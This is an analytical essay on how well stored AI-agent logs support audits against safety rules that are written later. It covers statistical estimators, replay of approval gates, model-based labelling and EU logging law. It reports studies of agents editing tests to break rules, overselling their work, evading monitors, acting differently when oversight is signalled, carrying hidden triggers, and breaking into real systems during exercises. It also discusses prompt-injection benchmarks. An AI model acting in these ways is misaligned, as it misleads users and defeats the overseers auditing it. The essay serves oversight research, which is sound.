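A session's importance weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. Suppose that at each step the new agent is either 22 percent more likely or 22 percent less likely than the old agent to write the recorded text, with equal chances. The ratio averages 1, as it must, and its square averages about 1.05. If this holds at every step whatever came before, the averages multiply. Over 200 steps, the squared weight averages 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. Dividing the number of sessions by that average gives the effective sample size:

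| Steps per session | Average squared weight | Effective size of a million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.7 | 377,000 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 87,000 |
| 100 | 132 | 7,600 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 58 |
| 400 | 299 million | Less than 1 |

A million logged sessions of 200 steps provide about as much information as 58 sessions of the new agent, even though the two agents are quite similar at each step. Most of the logged sessions have almost no weight (the median is about 0.006), and roughly one in a thousand account for half of the total weight. A small set of logs may contain none of those high-weight sessions, and the effective sample size calculated from its weights is then misleadingly large.

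Separately trained agents differ far more than this. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of models on question answering, web shopping and two text-based simulations. The natural logarithm of a run's weight reached an absolute value of 18 to 35, depending on the test, so the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Even with the logging model's own token probabilities, ordinary importance sampling nearly reversed the true ranking of policies in several tests. The version that divides by the sum of the weights often relied almost entirely on a single run.

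*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) found a similar result with medical records. The researchers used 500 patient trajectories to evaluate a language model that recommends treatments. They capped each step's ratio at 20, which affected 47 percent of the ratios, but the effective sample size was still only 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. A purely numerical model fitted to the clinicians' choices reached only 2.5, so the low effective sample size isn't limited to language models.

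### Making the weights smaller

An auditor can reduce the weights by ignoring some of the differences between the agents, at the price of an extra assumption.

Many differences between two texts don't matter for safety, so the auditor might group actions into a few kinds, such as "uses an outside service" and "anything else", and compare only how likely each agent is to choose each kind. Suppose only three of a session's 200 steps give the agent a reason to use the service, and the squared ratio at each of them averages 1.5. The session's squared weight then averages 1.5³, or about 3.4, so a million sessions give an effective sample of about 300,000. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives some reason to think that groups are more stable than exact texts. It hypothesizes that the sequence of tools an agent calls repeats across runs much more than the arguments it gives them. However,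 a group's probability is a sum over countless texts, so the auditor usually has to estimate it by sampling many replies from each model.

Grouping assumes that the old and new agents do much the same thing within each group. Suppose the old agent mostly sent short error messages to the outside service, while the new one sends whole files, so that 80 percent of its uses are harmful instead of 20 percent. The new agent's true harm rate is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percent, but the grouped estimate stays at 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent. Whether a call leaks data depends on the arguments the agent passes. The company should keep the full text, because a later criterion may require different groups.

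Judging single decisions avoids multiplication. The auditor gives the new agent each recorded history and looks only at what it does next. But the old agent produced those histories, and the new agent may get into different situations. *The Replay Gap*, a paper on systems that switch models mid-task, calls naive replay the "degenerate estimator" because it ignores this shift. Suppose the new coding agent tries to install more packages, so it is blocked in 20 percent of sessions instead of 10, and it does harm in a tenth of blocked sessions. Its harm rate is then 2 percent, but a test based on the old histories still gives 1 percent.

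A compromise is to weight by features of the history. The auditor replaces the long text with a short summary, such as the number of failed installations and whether the code is private, and compares how often the two agents reach each summary. This is the occupancy ratio with summaries in place of states, and it has the same two weaknesses. The summary may omit something that matters, and the auditor has to estimate how often the new agent reaches each summary.

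### What is provable about agents with memory

*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) studies how much data is needed, in the worst case, to evaluate policies that depend on history in partially observable environments. It proves that a broad class of methods, including importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and weighting by occupancies, cannot guarantee an accurate estimate from a polynomial number of runs. This holds even if the logging policy has no memory and chooses between two actions with equal probability.

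In the proof, two target policies keep choosing L and differ only after a long unbroken series of L's. Random logging produces 20 L's in a row about once in a million runs, so the logs almost never contain a history where the two policies differ.

That theorem covers methods that don't model the environment. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proves a stronger result when the logging policy also depends on history, as it does for any language-model agent. The paper constructs two environments in which an agent moves through corridors that look identical. The logs have good coverage by the usual measures, yet every estimator needs exponentially many runs, even if the auditor has complete descriptions of both candidate environments and the target policy.

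Real environments may be much easier than this worst case, as with the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that later observations reveal the hidden state when averaged over histories, and it leaves open the case where they reveal it after each particular history. For a coding agent, the results mainly rule out a general guarantee, so a certificate has to rely on specific facts about the agent or the proposed change.

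### Changing the rules around an agent

Many changes to an agent leave the model unchanged. For instance, a company might add an approval gate that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The model's probabilities stay the same, so old logs can be much more useful.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask which changes an organization can judge by replaying its logs. They apply the new rule to each recorded run up to the first step at which it would act differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

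- *Agree:* the new rule never acts differently, so the recorded outcome stands.
- *Stop:* the new rule would have ended the run. Harm before that point still counts, and the company declares what it assumes about harm afterward, normally that there is none.
- *Continue:* the new rule would have changed something and let the agent go on, for example by refusing a call and allowing another attempt.

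The harm rate of the changed system is the sum of three shares of all runs:

harm in agreeing runs + harm in stopped runs + harm in continuing runs.

The log determines the first term, and the log and the company's declaration determine the second. The third requires similar recorded cases, new runs or a worst-case range. The proof uses the fact that the two systems behave identically until a run reaches a point where they differ, so a run that never reaches one is equally likely under both.

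Suppose the company adds a gate that ends the old coding agent's session when the agent is about to use the outside service. In the toy case, the gate leaves 9,950 runs unchanged, none of which contain harm, and stops the other 50 before any harm, so replay gives a harm rate of 0. If the gate only refuses the call, those 50 runs continue, and the harm rate in the logged cases could be anything from 0 to 0.5 percent.

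Replay requires that both rules be deterministic given the recorded inputs, that nothing else change, and that the agent not anticipate the new rule. The log must also record when any harm occurred, or the auditor can't tell whether a stop would have come in time. In 300 logged runs, leaving out the timing raised the lowest harm ceiling that Zhao and colleagues could certify from 6.4 to 15.9 percent.

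Their main experiments used agents that run shell commands in a sandbox, with harm defined as breaking a stated rule. For a gate that stops runs, replaying 1,000 logs predicted a harm rate of 3.9 percent, and 1,000 live runs gave 3.0 percent, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance. They then used 7,200 logs of a stronger agent to judge two gates that refuse calls and allow retries:

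| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged runs in which the gate would refuse a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate if a refusal counts as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The ceiling was 25 percent, so the log alone wasn't enough to decide either case. Counting refusals as stops would have made gate 1 look acceptable when it wasn't. Restarting the blocked runs from saved points led to the correct decision on both gates.

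*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that logs recorded without a gate cannot settle this kind of question in general. Two systems can have identical runs without a gate, and identical risk scores from their monitors, but behave differently once a gate blocks the first action. One agent ends the session safely, while the other proposes a new violation. No method can distinguish these systems using their old logs and scores, because no old run contains a block.

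Ray also ran a small agent with and without gates on AgentDojo, a test of attacks that use planted text to hijack the agent. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 percent. A lighter gate blocked 12 percent of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of the 22 may be due to ordinary variation between runs, but an auditor who subtracted the blocked attacks from the log of ungated runs would have predicted none of them.

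An agent may also behave differently because it knows about a gate. Zhao and colleagues tested a stopping gate on the same 400 combinations of task and random seed, with and without mentioning the gate in the prompt. The unannounced gate aborted 153 runs, which was compatible with replay. The announced gate aborted 181, or 7 percentage points more (95 percent interval 1.9 to 12.0). There were 10 harmful runs with each version. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent was reacting to the gate itself or just to a changed prompt, but either way, replaying the unannounced logs underestimated the announced gate's abort rate.

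### Logs with randomized interventions

A company can avoid some of these problems by randomizing its rules while it collects the logs. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomized interventions at each decision point within a run. In two benchmarks, a stronger model had a 50 percent chance of reviewing each tool call the agent proposed, and could replace the call. Calls it didn't review ran as proposed. In another benchmark, a coding agent that failed a submission received either a neutral note or an adversarial one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests.

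| Benchmark | Agents | Runs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench Retail (customer service) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,280 per agent | Task success |
| ToolSandbox (simulated phone) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3,096 per agent | Task score |
| ImpossibleBench (coding, some tests contradictory) | Qwen3.5 Flash | 1,218 | Rule violation |

To estimate the effect of one intervention while later ones stay random, the researchers need to weight only that one decision. Its weight is the inverse of its probability, 1/0.5 = 2, no matter how long the run is. They used a doubly robust estimator with these known probabilities.

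The effects depended strongly on the situation. After the first failed submission, an adversarial note raised the probability of a violation by 3.3 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth, with one attempt left, the increase was 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9). The effect was 5.7 points when at least 80 percent of the tests passed, and close to zero when fewer than half did. An average over all decisions would have hidden the situations where the note had the largest effect.

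Evaluating a policy that governs the whole run is harder. If a run has ten tool calls, the random assignments match a given policy at all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. To use the other runs too, Sawarni and colleagues modeled the effect of a review as a linear function of features of the history, then corrected each run's outcome:

corrected outcome = Y + Σ [π(hₜ) − Aₜ] × effect(hₜ).

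Here Y is the recorded outcome, Aₜ is 1 if a review took place at decision t, and π(hₜ) is 1 if the policy would have required one. Suppose a run succeeded (Y = 1) after one review that the policy would not have required, and such reviews raise the success rate by 0.04. The corrected outcome is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Averaging the corrected outcomes over all runs estimates the policy's success rate.

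The researchers checked these estimates for nine review policies in τ-bench Retail, using 456 new runs of each policy. Both methods had estimated that all nine policies were better than never reviewing. For eight of the nine, the new result fell inside the model's 95 percent interval. This is encouraging evidence that logs can be used to predict how a new rule will affect a language-model agent, though the agents were small and the tests were standard.

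The policy estimates depend on the chosen features. For τ-bench Retail, the researchers picked 24 features by hand, such as whether an earlier tool call had failed. The intervals are valid only if the effects are linear in those features. For ToolSandbox, the researchers chose the model's structure after looking at diagnostics, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

An auditor could score the same runs with a cost function defined later instead of task success, if the log contains enough to apply it. The researchers randomized only reviews or notes, so the data still wouldn't show what happens if the company removes a tool or changes the model.

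### Replacing the model

A new model can change every step of a run, while a new gate changes only the steps where it acts. Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs using the recorded inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all 99, but a new model reproduced none. When they kept the original model and changed only the low-level code that ran it, 2 runs matched. When they changed its numerical precision, 1 matched.

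Many of the new model's differences may have been harmless changes in wording. Replay can't establish that, because the log doesn't show how the environment would have responded to the new model after the first difference. For a new model, the uncertainty therefore comes entirely from the runs that continue past that point, and without further assumptions the harm rate may be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so the company may not notice that its logs describe a different agent.

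Findings about the rules around one model may not carry over to another. In τ-bench Retail, reviewing read-only calls improved GPT-5 nano's success rate, but the average effect for Claude Haiku 5.5 was close to zero.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid weights by learning a simulator from the old agent's logs. Given the history and an action, the simulator generates a numerical representation of the next observation. The new agent uses this to choose its next action, and the process repeats until the simulated run ends. Another component predicts the reward. In six tests, the rank correlation between the estimates and the agents' real results averaged 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The best of five older estimators averaged 0.48, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of that estimator's success to rounding errors.

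Ranking agents this way could help a company decide which of several new agents to test first. It isn't enough to certify an agent, because the method can rank agents correctly and still estimate their harm rates badly, and it has no overall error bound. In five of the six tests, the researchers compared only five versions of one agent, which they created by mixing random actions into its behavior. The company would also have to retrain the reward component on new labels for any criterion it added later.

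### Behavior that nothing in the logs triggers

Suppose the coding agent uploads private code whenever a project contains a file with a certain name, but no logged project contained such a file. Its logs would be indistinguishable from those of an agent without this trigger, and the company could not reveal the difference by adding more sessions with the same kinds of projects.

A certificate for the recorded agent can still be correct if the trigger is merely rare. With no harm in 10,000 independent sessions, the harm rate under the same conditions is below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. If one project in 100,000 contains the triggering file, there is a 90 percent chance that the logs miss it, but the true harm rate is 0.001 percent. The certificate stops applying when the inputs change. If a popular programming tool starts creating that file in a tenth of all projects, the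 harm rate rises to 10 percent. An attacker who discovers the trigger can also cause the harm at will.

Signs of oversight can act as triggers too. Zhao and colleagues show that test results determine an agent's risk only for cues that occurred in testing. If every logged session contained some sign of oversight, the logs can't show how the agent behaves when it sees none.

When the company changes models, the auditor can give the new model the recorded histories and examine its next actions. This can reveal a trigger in the old inputs that the old agent ignored, but not a trigger that is missing from those inputs or that appears only after several steps the old agent would never have taken.

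## Can a later criterion be checked against what was recorded?

The estimates so far require an auditor to judge from the log whether a session was harmful under the new rule. The auditor can do this if the log contains the facts the rule depends on. If it doesn't, the auditor may still be able to find out how often those facts hold in sessions of that kind, which is enough to estimate a harm rate but not to judge any single session.

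### Two sessions with the same log

Two customers start from the same project template, and the coding agent gets stuck at the same point for both. Both logs show a failed installation, an upload of the project folder to a machine called "build-server", and a finished task. The first customer owns that machine, but in the second customer's case it belongs to a contractor who left last year. Only the second session sent code to an outsider, but someone reading the logs can't tell which session did, because nobody logged who owned the machines. The same problem arises if the first customer approved the upload by phone and the second did not.

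Write z for everything recorded about a session, and g(z) for the share of sessions with that record that are harmful under the rule. Then

expected harm rate = average of g(z) over all sessions.

If g(z) is 0 or 1 for every possible record, a careful reader can judge each session from its record. If g(z) is between 0 and 1 for some records, the auditor has to learn its value for those records from a source other than the log.

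Suppose the new rule allows the coding agent to use the outside service if the customer approved, and customers gave their approval by phone. The log doesn't record those approvals, so, as before, all 50 uses of the service are undecided and the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 percent. The company calls the customers from 20 of the 50 sessions, chosen at random, and 4 of them say they never approved. That suggests about 10 of the 50 sessions were harmful, and no more than 20 at 95 percent confidence. The harm rate in the recorded sessions is then about 0.1 percent, and at most 0.2 percent at the same confidence. The company still can't tell which of the other 30 sessions broke the rule.

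This works only if customers remember and answer. It also describes only the old agent. A new agent that asks for approval less often would have a larger share of harmful uses, even if its log entries looked the same.

### What to record before the rule exists

A company can't choose log fields to fit rules that it hasn't written. But rules about agents tend to depend on a few kinds of fact, and the company can record those:

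| What to record | A later rule that would need it |
| --- | --- |
| Full inputs and outputs of every tool call | No private code may leave the company |
| Everything shown to the model, including the user's messages | The agent may not obey instructions planted in a web page |
| Who took each action | The agent may not change a customer's settings, though the customer may |
| Permissions and approvals in force at each step | The agent may not use access that nobody gave it |
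| Exact model version and settings | Each model must stay within the limit separately |
| Probability of each action | Any rule, if the auditor wants to judge a different agent |
| Effects outside the system | No customer may lose data |

An audit can miss harmful behavior because the logs omit a small detail. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested automatic auditing on OpenAgentSafety, a set of simulated workplace tasks. Its logs record the number of the page element for each browser click, but not the text on the button or link. The filter that selected which actions to examine therefore couldn't identify what the agent had clicked, and it skipped two clicks that would have exposed harmful runs.

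The logging scheme they adopted, from an earlier system called AgentTrace, records the agent's actions and their results, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanged with outside resources. That covers much of the table, but a company would have to make sure the logs also include permissions, model versions and probabilities.

Effects outside the system are the hardest to capture because the agent often doesn't observe them. A log can show that the agent sent a file, but somebody may misuse the file months after the session ended. The company can make these effects traceable by attaching the session number to everything the agent sends or changes. If a customer later complains about a deleted database, the auditor can match the complaint to a session.

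None of this helps if the agent can alter the record, so the log should be stored where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

Storing full logs is cheap, since ten thousand sessions of 28,000 tokens each come to about a gigabyte of plain text. Rereading them for every new rule costs much more, which makes it tempting to keep only a summary.

### A precedent from medicine

In the early 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to apply a new criterion to old records. There was concern that antidepressants made some children and adolescents more likely to think about or attempt suicide. Drug companies had run placebo-controlled trials of these medicines in young patients, but had designed the trials to measure whether the medicines worked, not suicidality.

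The trials had nevertheless kept descriptions of *adverse events*, the bad things that happened to patients during treatment. *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* (Posner, Oquendo and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers turned these descriptions into data. The companies searched 25 trials and identified 427 possibly relevant events. Nine independent experts then classified the events into standard categories, with three randomly assigned experts rating each event. The experts did not know whether the patient had received the drug or the placebo, so their expectations about the drug couldn't influence the ratings. The FDA audited the approach and found that it transferred well to other raters.

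The FDA analyzed 24 trials with 4,582 patients. Sixteen trials concerned depression, and the rest concerned other conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. No patient had died by suicide. Patients on a drug had 1.95 times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior (95 percent interval 1.28 to 2.98), or about two extra cases per 100 patients. Only one trial showed a statistically significant increase by itself, so the FDA could hardly have found the effect without pooling the trials.

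This was possible because the drug was assigned at random, which made the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody had thought to measure. A difference between the groups under a criterion written years later was therefore still evidence about the drug. The narratives were just as important, because if the companies had kept only a count of "psychiatric adverse events", the experts would have had nothing to reclassify.

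The adverse-event reports depended on what patients mentioned and what staff wrote down, so they probably missed some cases. Missed cases distort a comparison between groups less than they distort the risk in each group. Suppose the true risks were 4 percent on the drug and 2 percent on placebo, and staff recorded half of the cases in each group. The recorded risks would be 2 and 1 percent, half their true size, but their ratio would still be 2. The ratio would also be wrong if staff recorded a larger share of cases in one group, perhaps because side effects brought patients on the drug to the clinic more often.

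A safety limit for an agent caps a rate, so an auditor can't count on omissions canceling out. The precedent fits better when a company has randomized something it logs, such as whether a stronger model reviews each tool call, and later wants to know whether that raised or lowered the rate of a newly defined harm.

Once the FDA knew what to look for, it recommended in 2010 that all trials in psychiatric patients routinely use an assessment that asks simple questions fixed in advance and maps to the same categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*. The paper's trials of two medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder predated the rating scale that the FDA cited, but their clinical reports were again detailed enough for researchers to classify the events afterward.

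### Having a model label the sessions

Experts can classify 427 events, but a busy coding agent produces more sessions than they can read, so auditors often use a language model to read them. They write the criterion as detailed instructions with examples, give the model one session at a time, and ask for a verdict. When a new rule appears, they change the instructions and rerun the model on the old logs.

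The model will make mistakes, and the share of sessions it flags is not the harm rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, which is the same as recall. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless sessions that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is p, then

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

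Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent flags 2 percent of sessions. The true rate of harmful sessions is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 percent. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 127 are harmful. The model flags 101 of them and misses 26. It also flags 99 harmless sessions, so about half of its 200 flags are wrong.

When harm is rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity:

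| Specificity | True harm rate if the model flags 2% |
| --- | --- |
| 98% | 0% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of reading. If the model flagged 10 of 1,000 sessions that people read and judged harmless, the specificity is 99 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The true harm rate could then be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2 percent, before accounting for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

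The uncorrected flag rate can also make a safe agent look unsafe. The old coding agent causes harm in 10 of 10,000 sessions. The same model would flag 8 of those and about 100 harmless ones. That is a flag rate of 1.1 percent, more than twice the company's limit. People could read all the flagged sessions and discard the false alarms, but they would still have to estimate how many harmful sessions the model missed.

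### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects for both kinds of error without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model labels every session, and people label a small random sample. The estimate is

average model label over all sessions + average of (human label − model label) over the sample.

The first part is the flag rate, and the second part corrects it. The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the model's label as the prediction. It is unbiased even if the model labels badly, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random.

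Suppose people read 500 of the 10,000 sessions. The model had flagged 10 of the 500, five of them wrongly, and had missed one harmful session. The correction is (1 − 5)/500 = −0.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimated harm rate from 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

How much the model's labels help depends on how accurate they are and on which sessions people read. The table shows approximate standard errors for the harm rate in the 10,000 recorded sessions, using the model from the example:

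| How people use 500 readings | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample, human labels only | 0.50 |
| Random sample, corrected as above | 0.50 |
| Random sample, model labels at half weight | 0.39 |
| All 200 flagged sessions and 300 others at random | 0.29 |

The basic correction gains nothing here because the model misjudges 1.2 percent of sessions, nearly as many as are harmful. The third method starts from the human average and adds half the difference between the model's flag rate in all sessions and its flag rate in the sample. Half is about the best weight here because about half of the flags are right. The last method does best because humans read the sessions where harm is most likely, which leaves uncertainty only about the sessions the model didn't flag.

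A more accurate model would help much more. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, the basic correction gives a standard error of 0.18 points. To match that without a model, people would have to read almost 3,900 sessions instead of 500.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the human readers also miss a kind of harm, for example because it appears deep in a long command output, the correction can't recover it.

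### How well models read agent logs

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could avoid rereading its logs for every new rule. One model reads each run once and writes a "ledger", a factual summary of what the agent did, without seeing any rule. Later, another model checks each new rule against the ledger alone. The researchers fixed the instructions for writing ledgers before they wrote the rules for one of their benchmarks, which makes that benchmark a fair test of criteria that come after the record.

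The study used 900 runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks, and eight sets of rules. Some rules banned a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others required the reader to combine facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. A script determined the correct answers from the tool results.

A small model reading ledgers was significantly more accurate than the same model reading full logs on four of the eight sets, and the other four showed no significant difference. Accuracy here is the *AUC*, the probability that the reader gives a rule-breaking run a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, where 0.5 is chance. On the rules that combined facts in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task, the small model scored 0.777 with ledgers. With full logs, it scored 0.706 and a larger model scored 0.713.

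Ledgers also saved tokens when there were several rules to check. Checking eight rules separately against a SHADE-Arena run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 without one. For a single rule, using a ledger took slightly more tokens than reading the full log.

The ledgers lost evidence that some rules needed. In one case, a ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount, which a spending limit depends on. The better ledgers, written as free-form accounts, still gave the recipient, amount or file together with the action in only 71 percent of cases. Reading the full log was clearly better in two situations:

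- On tasks where agents operated a computer, the full-log reader scored 0.896 and the ledger reader 0.770, because much of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs.
- On two rules about what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action, the ledger reader's AUC was 0.127 lower.

In a benchmark where the simulated customer also used tools, ledgers often left out who had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule. Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the full logs alongside the ledgers, since every later check will miss a fact that the ledger omits. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger writer.

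An audit can also use fewer tokens by examining only suspicious actions. Zhang, Yang and Xu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit 81 harmful and 68 harmless recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, checking either every action or only those that simple rules selected. When it checked every action, the model caught 81.5 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of the harmless ones, using an average of 47,800 tokens per run. When it checked only the selected actions, it caught 72.8 percent and wrongly flagged 5.9 percent, using an average of 14,600 tokens.

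Those selection rules came from five rounds of tuning on runs already known to be harmful or harmless. Before tuning, the selective audit caught only 37 percent of harmful runs. A company with a new criterion won't have labeled examples, so its audit may start closer to 37 percent. Anthropic's safeguards also sometimes refused an audit request, mostly for malicious runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. An auditor who dropped the refused runs could miss many of the harmful ones.

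These error rates are too high to measure a rare harm from flags alone. The next table applies them to logs in which 1 percent of runs are harmful:

| Reader | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, ledger, rules combining facts | 60% | Up to 10% | About 6% |
| Zhang, Yang and Xu, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 7% |
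| Zhang, Yang and Xu, selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Model in the example above | 80% | 1% | 45% |

The correction formula can't solve this by itself. The 11.8 percent comes from 8 false alarms in 68 harmless runs, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points, far larger than a harm rate of 1 percent. Runs in real use may also be easier or harder to judge than those in these benchmarks. Zhang, Yang and Xu included only runs on which two separate labels agreed, which probably removed many difficult cases.

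In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) reports that the research organization Transluce used a model to look for two kinds of misbehavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and others from its own staff's use of coding agents. The first, *overselling*, means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The second, *monitor evasion*, means weakening review or monitoring without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behavior was blatant or had serious consequences.

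| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce wrote detailed instructions for each behavior, tried them on 100 random sessions, and revised them after people checked the severe cases and compared the verdicts with a small set of human labels. It then had a second model argue against each severe verdict and used the disagreements to revise the instructions further. Claude Opus 5 made the final judgments.

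The model's flag rate in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions rounds to 0.0 percent. That rate includes any false alarms, so the model wrongly flags at most about 0.1 percent of such sessions. If it was as reliable on the public dataset, false alarms explain little of the 1.9 percent flagged there, but the public sessions may contain more borderline behavior. The checks provide less evidence about missed cases, because reviewing flagged sessions cannot reveal them.

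A session log is also better evidence of overselling than of monitor evasion. To judge overselling, a reader compares what the agent told the user with the tool outputs the agent had received, and a session log normally contains both. In one example, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user, and the agent filed a list of decisions that the user had supposedly made. The transcript alone shows that this was false. Whether an action counts as monitor evasion depends on whether the user permitted it, and the user could have done so in a meeting or an earlier session. Some flagged sessions may therefore have been authorized, and even a better reader couldn't tell from the log.

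### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

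The article does not explicitly require most of the data an auditor might need to check an unforeseen criterion, such as full tool inputs or action probabilities. Companies must decide which events are "relevant" to risk, and they can do so only for risks they have already thought of. For example, a coding agent's log could record every upload but not who owned the server that received it.

Two other articles set how long companies must keep these logs. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data-protection law.

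As of December 2026, none of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

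The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data that the office needs to assess compliance. Such an order can preserve logs only if the company hasn't already deleted them.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short to check a later criterion. The earliest incident found in Anthropic's July 2026 search happened in April, so a six-month archive would have contained it. But suppose the old coding agent's 10,000 sessions were spread evenly over a year and the company writes its rule at the end of that year. If it deletes logs after six months, it has 5,000 sessions left, and the upper bound on the old agent's harm rate rises from 0.17 to about 0.21 percent. If the company had replaced the agent more than six months before writing the rule, it would have no logs of that agent.

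The six months are a minimum, which datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But agent logs can contain names, messages, passwords and private files, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep personal data only as long as a specified purpose requires. Checking logs against a safety rule that doesn't exist yet is a weak purpose. People can also ask a company to erase their data in some circumstances. The AI Act itself also requires deletion in some cases. For example, if police use a biometric system to search for a suspect and the required authorization is refused, Article 26 requires them to stop and delete the personal data linked to that use.

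Deletion can also bias the sample, because the deleted sessions may not be typical. Customers with private code are probably more likely to request erasure, and their sessions are the ones in which the coding agent could leak something. Suppose the company has erased 200 of its 10,000 sessions and finds 10 harmful ones among the rest. If it knows nothing about the erased sessions, the harm rate in the full set could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.1 percent, so the company can no longer show that it met its 0.5 percent limit.

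The company can reduce this problem by keeping a short entry, without personal data, for each erased session. The entry would give the model version and the kinds of action the agent took. If the entries show that the agent used the outside service in only 2 of the 200 erased sessions, the range for a rule about that service narrows to between 0.10 and 0.12 percent. The entries would not help with a rule about what the agent wrote in its messages.

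## What does a search of old logs prove when it finds little?

Anthropic still had its old logs when the Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason to search them. It began the search in July 2026 and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

All three incidents happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and in six runs a model got into a real organization's systems. Four of those runs reached the same organization.

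### Three rounds of searching

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to search, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. One of those runs, from January, contained a fourth incident. A company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had that transcript by August.

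Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that do part of another agent's task. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no other case of similar or worse severity.

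| Transcripts searched | Incidents found | Harmful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 3 | 6 |
| The set missed the first time | 1 | 1 |
| About 481 million, of many kinds | The same 4 | The same 7 |

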